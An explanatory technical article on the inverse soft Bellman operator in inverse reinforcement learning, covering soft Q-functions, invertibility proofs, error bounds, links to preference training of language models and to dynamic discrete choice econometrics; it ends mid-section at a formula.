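# The inverse soft Bellman operator: replacing rewards with soft Q-functions in inverse reinforcement learning

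## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning solve, and why is it nested?

The inverse soft Bellman operator is a formula that turns a table of long-run action values into the one reward function that would produce them. Its main use is in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function written by a designer and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

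Inverse reinforcement learning matters because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to score. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even inserting a peg from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function, whereas car makers can gather driving demonstrations cheaply from their customers. In an early application to real roads, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, to infer the penalty, in seconds, that drivers assign to a turn or a mile of local road (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

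### Decision processes and occupancy measures

Forward and inverse reinforcement learning use the same model, the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, next-state probabilities P(s'|s,a), a distribution p0 over starting states, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state.

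A courier starts at a depot and can either wait there or leave for the road, where the only action is to drive, forever. Suppose the courier chooses between waiting and leaving by tossing a fair coin at each step, and γ = 0.9. The chance of still being at the depot after t steps is 0.5^t, so the depot's discounted share of the courier's time is 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 2/11. Half of that share goes to waiting and half to leaving. The remaining 9/11 of the courier's discounted time goes to driving.

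Those three numbers (1/11, 1/11, 9/11) are the policy's occupancy measure. In general:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to 1. The average reward under a policy is then a weighted sum, E_π[r] = Σ ρ_π(s,a)·r(s,a), which equals 1−γ times the expected discounted return.

Occupancy measures have a simple shape. They are exactly the non-negative solutions of one linear equation per state, which balances the time spent in the state against the time flowing into it:

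Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1−γ)·p0(s) + γ·Σ P(s|s',a')·ρ(s',a'), with the last sum over all s' and a'

For the depot, this gives 2/11 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/11. Each solution also corresponds to a single policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_b ρ(s,b), at least on the states that policy reaches. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses these two older results to turn a search over policies into a search over a convex set.

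### Why a bonus for randomness gives a softmax

A policy that maximises reward alone can always be deterministic: in each state, take the action with the highest value. As a model of people this breaks at once, since a single wrong turn would have probability zero. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness, so that the best policy maximises

E_π[r] + H(π), where H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)]

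As Gleave and Toyer explain, the bonus lets the model treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so every possible demonstration has some positive probability. H is the *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The entropy of whole trajectories would also count randomness in the environment, and maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

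The form of the best policy follows from a problem with one state. Let the actions have values Q_a, and choose probabilities p_a to maximise

Σ_a p_a·Q_a − Σ_a p_a·log p_a, subject to Σ_a p_a = 1

The slope of the entropy is infinite where a probability reaches zero, so the best choice gives every action some weight. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, finishes the proof in two lines. With a multiplier η for the constraint, the first-order condition is Q_a − log p_a − 1 − η = 0, which makes p_a proportional to exp(Q_a):

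p_a = exp(Q_a) / Σ_b exp(Q_b)

This is the softmax, and it is the only maximizer because the objective is strictly concave. Taking logs gives Q_a − log p_a = log Σ_b exp(Q_b), which is the same for every action. The objective's maximum value is the average of this quantity over actions, so it equals the same number, called the "log-sum-exp" of the action values.

With two actions worth 2 and 1, the softmax puts about 73% probability on the better one. The expected value is 1.73 and the entropy is 0.58, and their sum, 2.31, equals log(e² + e). The log-sum-exp always lies between the largest value and the largest value plus the log of the number of actions. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) records that, for an entropy bonus of weight δ, the maximum gap above the largest value is δ times that log. As the weight goes to zero, the gap vanishes and the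 result becomes the ordinary maximum. The weight here is 1 throughout.

With many states, each state poses the same small problem, except that the value of an action now includes what follows it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, set out the resulting system, which at weight 1 reads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')]

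V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q is the soft Q-function, V is the soft value, and the first line is the soft Bellman equation. Each reward has exactly one best policy under this system, though several rewards can share the same best policy.

Q appears on both sides of the equation once V is substituted in, so finding it usually takes iteration. This is true in the courier example even when every reward is zero. The road offers no reward and no choice of action, so its soft value is 0. The depot's value must satisfy V = log(exp(0.9·V) + 1), and repeated substitution gives V of about 1.80. The best policy then waits 84% of the time, even though neither action earns a reward, because entropy is available only at the depot.

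### The max-min objective

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E, or from samples of it, and looks for r. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write the maximum-entropy version as

max over r, min over π: E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

For a fixed r, the minimization over π is the entropy-regularized problem from the last few paragraphs with its sign flipped. Its solution is the strongest competitor to the expert under that reward. The first term is the expert's reward, and the next two subtract the competitor's reward and entropy.

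Maximising over r means searching for a reward that makes the expert optimal. The expert's own policy is always one of the candidates for π, and choosing it cancels the first two terms. Leaving ψ aside, the inner minimum can therefore never exceed −H(π_E), and it equals −H(π_E) exactly when the expert's policy is the best one for r.

The last term, ψ, is a convex penalty on the reward, included because demonstrations are finite. In a large environment, most states appear in the data once or never, and a state that appears once looks like one where the expert always takes the same action. A softmax gives every action positive probability, so no finite reward reproduces that pattern, and the objective keeps rising as the reward gap between the seen and unseen actions grows. Ho and Ermon add ψ because they search over all reward functions, a class large enough to overfit any finite dataset.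 A penalty that is infinite outside some allowed set also works as a hard constraint, for example on the size of rewards.

### Swapping the max and the min

Ho and Ermon showed that the same problem has a second reading, in which no reward appears. It needs one tool, the convex conjugate of ψ:

ψ*(x) = sup over r of [ Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a) − ψ(r) ]

For a single number and ψ(r) = r², the bracket x·r − r² peaks at r = x/2, so ψ*(x) = x²/4.

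For a fixed reward, the objective is convex in the occupancy measure of π, because E_π[r] is linear in it and −H is strictly convex. For a fixed policy, it is concave in r: a linear function minus a convex one. With finitely many states and actions the occupancy measures form a compact convex set, and a standard minimax theorem lets the two operations change places. Writing the expectations as sums then gives

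min over π: sup over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)·r − ψ(r) ] − H(π)

and the supremum is the definition of the conjugate at ρ_E − ρ_π, so the problem is

min over π: ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)

(Ho and Ermon use costs and unnormalised occupancies, so their signs and scale differ.) By strict convexity, the minimising policy here is the same one that reinforcement learning would return for the recovered reward. Inferring a reward and then optimising it therefore amounts to imitation, where ψ* measures how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's. With no penalty (ψ = 0), ψ* is 0 when the two occupancies agree and infinite otherwise, so the learner must match the expert exactly. On a finite sample, the learner could then never visit a state-action pair missing from the data.

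### What the inner loop costs

The direct way to solve the max-min problem is gradient ascent on r. Ignoring ψ, the slope of the objective in r(s,a) at the current best policy is ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a).

Suppose the expert is the coin-tossing courier and the search starts from zero reward. The best policy for zero reward waits 84% of the time, and its occupancy is 0.34 on waiting, 0.07 on leaving and 0.60 on driving. The expert's occupancy is 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82. The first gradient step changes each reward in proportion to the difference, lowering it for waiting (0.25) and raising it for driving (0.22) and, slightly, for leaving. The old soft value of 1.80 and the policy derived from it are now wrong, so the fixed-point equation must be solved again before the next step.

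Gleave and Toyer's algorithm has this nested structure. Each pass through its loop runs soft value iteration to convergence for the current reward, then takes one gradient step on the reward.

Each sweep of soft value iteration multiplies the worst error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error a thousandfold can take nearly 700 sweeps. Kang puts the work per sweep at the number of states times the number of actions. A grid over a continuous state space grows exponentially with its dimension, so 100 points per axis make a million cells in three dimensions and a trillion in six. The sweeps also require the transition probabilities, which the learner may have to estimate first.

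Sampling-based inner loops have a similar problem. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) cites on the order of 1/ε² soft Q-learning steps per policy improvement to get within ε of the right Q-function, and calls that impossible in practice. It instead cuts the inner loop short and lengthens it by one step each round, and the method still converges. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps an inner control problem, but updates its policy after each new expert sample instead of waiting for whole trajectories.

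Making the inner loop fast enough for road networks has taken a lot of engineering. Ziebart and colleagues had over 300,000 road segments as states, and sped up the computation significantly by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good paths. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) had 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They split the world into regions with a separate reward model for each, and ran the computationally intensive soft backups for only a limited number of steps, using a faster shortest-path planner for the rest of each route. The resulting policy raised route accuracy by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. Training the global model still took so much computation that they made most of their comparisons between algorithms on a smaller set of metropolitan areas.

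### The adversarial alternative

The swapped problem solves only for a policy, but computing ψ* still requires maximizing over rewards, and the learner's occupancy can usually be obtained only by running the policy. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks without solving either side completely. A discriminator D(s,a) learns to classify state-action pairs as the learner's or the expert's. The policy receives −log D(s,a) as its reward, so it learns to collect pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The algorithm repeatedly samples some trajectories, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes one cautious step on the policy.

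GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance on nearly all the simulated-robot tasks and dataset sizes tested, and on the hardest task, a 3D humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size. It needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true reward. That is roughly one full reinforcement learning run in total, instead of one per reward update.

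The larger difficulty is that the two networks train against each other, so each one's target moves whenever the other improves. Kang notes that in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of GAIL, the alternating updates can fail to converge, collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour, or settle at a poor solution. Garg and colleagues describe these methods as sensitive to hyperparameters and small implementation details, and Barnes and colleagues avoided learning an explicit policy partly because of the instability. GAIL also doesn't recover the expert's reward. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as Kang points out, so its output doesn't reveal the expert's preferences.

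Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replace the nested loops with a single loop that still estimates a reward explicitly. Garg and colleagues instead drop the separate reward model. Once Q is known, the softmax gives the best policy in closed form, so if Q also determines the reward, neither the inner loop nor the second network is necessary.

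## How can a soft Q-function stand in for a reward?

The soft Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')], defines Q from a reward. Solving it for the reward takes one subtraction:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s')]

The expectation runs over the states s' that can follow action a in state s. V depends only on Q (and on a policy, if one is fixed in advance), so if we know the transition probabilities, we can compute a Q-function's reward in a single pass. Computing a Q-function from a reward takes more work because it requires soft value iteration. An algorithm that searches over Q-functions avoids this iteration because it only needs to compute rewards from Q-functions.

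With a discount factor below 1 and finitely many states and actions, each reward has exactly one soft Q-function. A search over soft Q-functions therefore misses no reward, and no two Q-functions give the same reward.

### Two versions of the operator

The formula depends on whose soft value goes into it. For a fixed policy π, the soft value of Q is V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], and the inverse soft Bellman operator is

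(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V^π(s')]

For the best policy, the soft value is V*(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), and the operator becomes

(T* Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V*(s')]

T^πQ is the reward for which Q gives the long-run value of following π, and T*Q is the reward for which Q gives the long-run value of acting optimally.

T^π is affine in Q (a linear map plus a constant), so it maps the average of two Q-functions to the average of their rewards. This doesn't hold for T*. Suppose two Q-functions value the actions in some state at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each gives that state a soft value of 2.127, but their average, (1, 1), gives it 1.693. T* therefore maps the average Q-function to a higher reward than the average of the two rewards.

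They do agree at one policy, the softmax of Q, written π_Q. There Q(s,a) − log π_Q(a|s) equals V*(s) for every action, so V^π equals V* and T*Q = T^π Q when π = π_Q. For any other policy, substituting Q(s,a) = V*(s) + log π_Q(a|s) into V^π gives

V^π(s) = V*(s) − Σ_a π(a|s)·log[π(a|s) / π_Q(a|s)]

The sum is the KL divergence from π to π_Q, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative, so T^πQ is never below T*Q.

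### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, x and y, and two actions. From either state, L leads to x and R leads to y. Let γ = 0.5, and choose a Q-function without considering any reward. Its values for L and R are 1 and 0 in state x, and 0 and 2 in state y. The soft values are V*(x) = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313 and V*(y) = log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.127, and T* gives the rewards in the last column.

| State, action | Q | Next state | γ·V*(next state) | Reward |
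|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, L | 1 | x | 0.657 | 0.343 |
| x, R | 0 | y | 1.063 | −1.063 |
| y, L | 0 | x | 0.657 | −0.657 |
| y, R | 2 | y | 1.063 | 0.937 |

Moving from x to y gives an immediate reward of −1.063, but its Q-value is 0 because the discounted value of y is 1.063. The best policy for these rewards is the softmax of Q, which chooses L in x 73% of the time and R in y 88% of the time.

Replacing the best policy with a coin toss, while keeping the same Q-function, lowers the soft values to 1.193 and 1.693. T^π then returns rewards of 0.403, −0.847, −0.597 and 1.153, all higher than before. A coin toss is a worse policy, so the rewards must be higher to produce the same Q-values.

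If the reward is instead held fixed, the soft Q-function changes with the policy. Under the rewards in the table, the coin-tossing policy has soft Q-values of 0.80, −0.36, −0.20 and 1.64, each lower than the corresponding optimal value of 1, 0, 0 and 2. Rewards and soft Q-functions therefore pair one-to-one only after choosing either a fixed π or the optimal policy.

### Why T^π has an inverse

Write P^π for the matrix that averages a function over the next state and the next action: (P^π f)(s,a) = E[f(s',a')], with s' drawn from the environment and a' from π. In vector form, the definition of T^π says

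r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π)

Subtracting log π from both sides puts Q − log π in both places on the right:

r − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π)

It remains to invert the matrix I − γP^π. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so applying γP^π shrinks the largest entry of any vector to at most γ times its old size. The series I + γP^π + (γP^π)² + …, called the Neumann series, therefore converges. Multiplying it by I − γP^π cancels every term except I, so the series is the inverse. The result is

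Q = (I − γP^π)^(-1)(r − log π) + log π

Every reward gives exactly one Q, which completes Garg and colleagues' proof. If π never takes some action, log π is infinite for that action, but the equivalent form Q = (I − γP^π)^(-1)(r − γP^π log π) still works if we count 0·log 0 as 0.

Written out along a trajectory that starts with s and a, the formula is the usual definition of a soft Q-function:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_{t≥1} γ^t · E[r(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t)]

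The series alone would include an entropy bonus for the first action. The final "+ log π" removes this bonus because Q is defined for a first action that has already been chosen.

That term is easy to overlook, and one published version of the proof omits it. The conclusion still holds, since adding a fixed vector to a one-to-one map leaves it one-to-one, but the formula then returns the wrong numbers. In the two-state example, with π the softmax of Q, it gives 1.313 for both actions in x and 2.127 for both actions in y. These are the soft values of the states, and a softmax over them would give both actions equal probability in each state. Adding log π, which is −0.313 and −1.313 in x and −2.127 and −0.127 in y, gives the correct values of 1 and 0 in x and 0 and 2 in y.

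The argument does not require a finite number of states. *SequenceMatch* (2023), which treats text generation as imitation learning, applies it to an infinite matrix because there are infinitely many possible texts. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the version of the operator without entropy, Q − γP^πQ, and notes that it is invertible on bounded functions.

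When the state space is infinite, different Q-functions can have the same reward unless Q is required to be bounded. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a single action moves from each state to the next, and γ = 0.5. The Q-function that is 0 everywhere has reward 0. So does Q(n) = 2^n, because 2^n − 0.5·2^(n+1) = 0. This second function gives every state a positive value even though the reward is always 0. It grows without limit as n increases, so requiring Q to be bounded excludes it.

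### Why T* has an inverse

The proof fixes a reward and shows that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for that reward. There is no matrix to invert because T* isn't affine.

The first step concerns log-sum-exp. Let f and g be two lists of action values that differ by at most Δ in any entry. Then f(a) ≤ g(a) + Δ for every action. Taking exponentials, summing over actions and taking the log gives

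log Σ_a exp f(a) ≤ log Σ_a exp g(a) + Δ

The same holds with f and g exchanged, so the two log-sum-exps also differ by at most Δ. Kang gives this argument and then uses it to show that the soft Bellman operator, Q → r + γ·E[V*(s')], is a contraction. If we apply the operator to two Q-functions that differ by at most Δ, the rewards cancel in the difference. The soft values differ by at most Δ, averaging over next states can't widen that gap, and the discount multiplies it by γ, so the new Q-functions differ by at most γΔ.

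If two different Q-functions both solved the equation, the operator would leave both unchanged, and the gap between them would have to be at most γ times itself. That forces the gap to be zero. A solution also exists, because repeated application changes Q by geometrically shrinking steps, and the steps add up to a finite total. (This is Banach's fixed-point theorem.)

Each reward r therefore has exactly one Q with Q = r + γ·E[V*(s')], or equivalently T*Q = r. Since Q solves the soft Bellman equation for the reward T*Q, the softmax of Q is the best policy for that reward. A single Q-function thus encodes both a reward and the best policy for it. The argument also works with an ordinary maximum in place of log-sum-exp, as *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows for continuous Q-functions.

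Starting from the four rewards of the two-state example and a Q-function of zero, soft value iteration recovers the original Q-function like this:

| Sweep | Q(x,L) | Q(x,R) | Q(y,L) | Q(y,R) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.690 | −0.717 | −0.310 | 1.283 | 0.717 |
| 2 | 0.798 | −0.329 | −0.202 | 1.671 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.883 | −0.157 | −0.117 | 1.843 | 0.157 |
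| 4 | 0.936 | −0.076 | −0.064 | 1.924 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.966 | −0.037 | −0.034 | 1.963 | 0.037 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The proof guarantees that each sweep at least halves the largest error. The first sweep cuts it by more than half, and later sweeps cut it by almost exactly half. By then, the four errors are nearly equal, and log-sum-exp passes a constant shift through unchanged, so only the discount reduces them. Computing the rewards from the Q-function took no sweeps.

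The map also has a second form, which separates the policy from the value. Substituting Q(s,a) = V*(s) + log π_Q(a|s) gives

r(s,a) = log π_Q(a|s) + V*(s) − γ·E[V*(s')]

Belomestny and colleagues prove that every reward whose best policy is π has this form, and that any function of the state can take the place of V*. The policy alone therefore doesn't determine V*, even though the map between Q and r is one-to-one. If V* is zero everywhere, then Q = r = log π_Q. This is the only case in which the long-run value equals the immediate reward for every action, whatever the transitions.

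### How errors carry over

A learned Q-function is never exact, so it matters how far an error in Q can move the reward. Suppose two Q-functions differ by at most ε. Their soft values differ by at most ε too, and subtracting the definitions of their rewards gives

largest reward difference ≤ (1 + γ)·ε

In the other direction, suppose two rewards differ by at most δ. By the soft Bellman equation, the largest gap between their Q-functions is at most δ plus γ times that same gap, and rearranging gives

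largest Q difference ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Both bounds also hold for T^π, as long as the policy is the same on both sides. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for rewards with adjustable parameters, the soft Q-function changes by at most a constant times the change in the parameters.

Neither bound can be improved in general. In the two-state example, raising both Q-values in x by 0.1 and lowering both in y by 0.1 attains the first bound, because the reward for going from x to y rises by 0.15, which is 1 + γ times the error. Adding 0.1 to every reward attains the second, because every Q-value rises by 0.2, or 0.1/(1 − γ).

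With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the second factor is 100. A reward of 1 at every step adds 100 to Q, and entropy can add more. If a problem has no rewards and each state has four actions that all lead to the same next state, the soft value of each state is log 4 / 0.01 = 138.6, and every Q-value is 137.2. The operator has to recover the reward of zero by subtracting 0.99 × 138.6 from 137.2.

So an error that is small relative to Q can be large relative to the reward. If a neural network fits these Q-values to within 1%, each one can be off by about 1.4. If the errors have opposite signs in a state and its successors, the recovered reward is off by about 2.7. But if every Q-value is too high by the same 1.4, the reward is off by only 0.014. The effect of an error therefore depends on whether it varies along the agent's path.

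The same gap in scale means that limiting Q does little to limit the reward. If rewards are at most R_max in size, soft Q-values are at most (R_max + log |A|)/(1 − γ) in size, where |A| is the number of actions. Garg and colleagues suggest enforcing a reward limit of 1/2 by squashing the network's output into this range. For four actions and γ = 0.99, the range is −189 to 189. Every Q-function whose rewards are within the limit fits in this range, but so do some whose rewards are in the hundreds, such as one that is near 189 in one state and near −189 in the next.

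The factor of 100 is a worst case for the policy and often doesn't apply. The log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V*(s), so it changes by at most twice the error in Q. A reward error of 0.01 can therefore change a log-probability by up to 2, which changes the probability by a factor of about 7. But if the error is the same 0.01 everywhere, all Q-values rise by 1 and the policy stays the same.

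### What the operator requires from the environment

The map from Q to r involves no iteration, but it does involve the expectation over s'. Suppose R in state x now fails a fifth of the time and leaves the agent in x. The expected soft value after R drops from 2.127 to 1.964, so the reward that corresponds to the same Q-value of 0 changes from −1.063 to −0.982. A Q-function therefore specifies a reward only together with the transition probabilities. Garg and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of their method because it prevents simple reuse of the recovered rewards in an environment with different dynamics.

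When the transition probabilities are unknown, samples can replace them. Garg and colleagues compute a reward for each observed transition,

r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γ·V(s')

and averaging it over next states gives exactly the reward for s and a. In the slippery version of the example, R from x has a transition reward of −1.063 when it reaches y and −0.657 when it doesn't, and the average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is −0.982. The samples have to come from the environment itself or from a learned model of it. For a state and action that nobody has tried, the data provide Q(s,a), if the network generalises to it, but no s' to subtract.

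With continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot arm, the sum inside V* becomes an integral that usually has no closed form, so T* usually can't be computed exactly. Garg and colleagues then train a separate policy to approximate the softmax of Q, and use T^π with that policy. If the approximation is imperfect, the rewards from T^π exceed those from T* by γ times the expected KL divergence at the next state.

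### What happens without discounting

Both proofs relied on γ < 1. To see what goes wrong at γ = 1, add a constant c to every Q-value. All soft values rise by c as well, so

T*(Q + c) = T*Q + (1 − γ)·c

With γ = 1 the last term vanishes, and any reward that has a Q-function has infinitely many, though most rewards have none. In an infinite-horizon problem with one state, T* at γ = 1 reduces to r(a) = Q(a) − log Σ_b exp Q(b). The right-hand side is a log-probability, so only rewards whose exponentials sum to 1 have a Q-function. If there are two actions and both have zero reward, the exponentials sum to 2, and soft value iteration adds log 2 to the Q-values at every sweep and never converges.

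If the task has a last step, the map between Q-values and rewards becomes one-to-one. At the last step there is no future, so Q equals r. At each earlier step, the reward is the Q-value minus the soft value of the next state, so the rewards can be computed backward from the end. Suppose an agent first chooses A or B and then makes one final choice. Let the Q-values be 1 for A and 0 for B, then 1 and 0 for the final choice after A, and 0 and 2 for the final choice after B. The final rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 2. The first-step rewards are 1 − 1.313 = −0.313 for A and 0 − 2.127 = −2.127 for B. Adding 10 to every Q-value leaves the first-step rewards unchanged but raises the final ones by 10, so Q-values that differ by a constant no longer give the same rewards.

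*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case because training language models on human preferences typically uses no discounting. The state is the text so far, an action appends one token (a word or part of a word), and the value after the end-of-text token is zero. The text can only grow, so no state repeats and the backward argument applies. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions match one to one. Its soft Bellman equation also includes the log-probability of the token under a fixed reference model, but that term doesn't depend on Q, so the map stays one-to-one.

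The sum of rewards over a whole text also becomes simple. The soft value that one step subtracts is the soft value the next step starts from, so nearly everything cancels:

total reward = V*(s0) + Σ_t log[π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)]

This assumes an entropy weight of 1, and π_ref is the reference model. Two answers to the same prompt share V*(s0), so a comparison between them depends only on the model's probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization trains a language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues use this property of comparisons to show that the method can be derived as learning a Q-function token by token.

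It also follows that the logits of any language model, the scores it turns into token probabilities, are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true even of a model with random weights, so some further assumption has to connect the reward to anything people care about. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that applies the inverse soft Bellman operator to the logits of an ordinary pretrained model and uses the result as a general-purpose reward. The method's theoretical justification assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, and how useful the reward is depends on how close the text comes to that.

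Problems with no discounting and no end require more work, and their usual objective is the long-run average reward per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) studies large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others. When that distribution is held fixed, each agent faces an ordinary decision process. The paper assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single long-run pattern of visits to the states. It also assumes some randomness that no choice can avoid: each possible next state y has a minimum probability ξ(y), whatever the current state and action, and these minimums have a sum strictly between 0 and 1.

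The method subtracts ξ from the transition probabilities. The subtracted part contributes the same number to every Q-value, so removing it only shifts Q by a constant and leaves the policy unchanged. The remaining weights sum to κ, which is 1 minus the total of ξ. The soft Bellman operator with these weights is a contraction with factor κ, so each reward again has exactly one Q-function, and solving the soft Bellman equation for r gives the inverse.

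The two-state example does not meet this condition because L never leads to y and R never leads to x. If each action instead leads to the wrong state a fifth of the time, the minimum probability of reaching each state is 0.2, and κ = 0.6. Subtracting these minimums leaves a weight of 0.6 on the intended state and 0 on the other. The undiscounted problem with these random transitions therefore has the same equations as the original deterministic problem with a discount factor of 0.6. The Q-values 1, 0, 0 and 2 then correspond to rewards of 0.212, −1.276, −0.788 and 0.724.

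## Where did the inversion come from, and does it need entropy?

Economists were fitting models with the soft Bellman equation in the 1980s, and those models had no entropy bonus. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models how the maintenance chief of a bus company decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. The chief could decide differently for two buses with the same mileage because he knew things about them that Rust did not. Dynamic discrete choice models like this one treat the missing information as a random shock to the reward of each action.

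### Random shocks instead of an entropy bonus

The agent in such a model sees a fresh shock ε_a for every action and takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε_a, so it never randomises. The shocks are usually assumed to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with location δ, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−(x − δ))).

This distribution is convenient because the largest of several Gumbel draws is also Gumbel. The best total is below x only if every total is, so the probabilities multiply:

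Π_a exp(−exp(−(x − δ − Q(s,a)))) = exp(−exp(−(x − δ)) · Σ_a exp Q(s,a))

The right-hand side is the original distribution shifted up by log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). With δ = −0.577, the shocks average zero and the expected value of the highest total is this log-sum-exp. The probability that a given action has the highest total is its softmax probability. Kang proves from this that the shock model and the entropy model have the same Q-function and the same policy for every reward. Records of states and actions therefore can't show whether an agent randomises or responds to private information.

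The entropy bonus also corresponds to the average shock of the chosen action. In the earlier example of two actions worth 2 and 1, chosen 73% and 27% of the time, the agent picks the worse action only when that action's shock is unusually favourable. An action's average shock when it is chosen is −log π(a|s), which is 0.31 for the better action and 1.31 for the worse one, so value plus shock averages 2.31 in both cases. Weighted by how often each action is chosen, the average shock is 0.58, which is the entropy of the policy.

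If the shocks have a nonzero mean, every Q-value shifts by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. With δ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the shift is 0.9 × 0.577 / 0.1, or about 5.2.

### What the economists inverted

Rust inferred rewards from behaviour but used the Bellman equation in the forward direction. His nested fixed-point algorithm solves the equation for each candidate set of reward parameters, then checks how well the resulting choice probabilities fit the data.

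Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, removed the repeated solving by inverting the choice rule. With Gumbel shocks, the log of the softmax gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

If the chief replaces 10% of engines at some mileage, keeping the engine must be worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 more than replacing it. Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities determine value differences for a broad class of shock distributions, including many with no such simple formula. Observed frequencies can then replace the inner loop. They don't determine the overall level of the Q-values in each state, so fixing that level requires an extra assumption, such as a known reward for one action. Once the level is fixed, the soft Bellman equation gives the rewards.

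Machine learning researchers developed maximum-entropy methods largely separately from economists. In 2021, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues described the links between maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the economists' algorithms as previously unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) treats both traditions as the single task of finding a reward and a soft value function that satisfy the soft Bellman equation and make the observed actions as likely as possible.

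### From state values to rewards

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) turned values into rewards by an explicit formula in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. In their setting the agent has no list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays the KL divergence between its choice and the "passive" probabilities p(s'|s) that would apply if it did nothing. Rewards depend only on the state. Without discounting, and with their costs rewritten as rewards, the best value satisfies

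V(s) = r(s) + log Σ_s' p(s'|s)·exp V(s')

Taking exponentials makes this equation linear in exp V, which is why the problem is called "linearly solvable". Dvijotham and Todorov fit V to observed transitions by maximum likelihood, which is a convex problem, and then solve the equation for r(s). For example, if the passive dynamics lead left or right with equal probability, and V is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, then the agent goes right 73% of the time and the reward of its current state is V(s) − 0.62.

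The method recovers a reward from V alone, with no inner loop. It applies only where the agent can reshape the transition probabilities in this way, which leaves out most environments with a fixed set of actions.

### The inversion without entropy

A third line of work began with classifiers. One way to imitate an expert is to train a classifier that scores every action and picks the one with the highest score, much as a reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest Q-value. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* builds on this resemblance. One of its algorithms, Cascaded Supervised IRL, treats the classifier's scores as a Q-function and converts them to rewards with a "reversed Bellman equation".

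In 2014, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, put the same expression into the classifier's training objective, as a penalty on the size of the implied rewards. The same three researchers then studied the inversion in its own right in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their "inverse optimal Bellman operator" is

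r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[max_b Q(s',b)]

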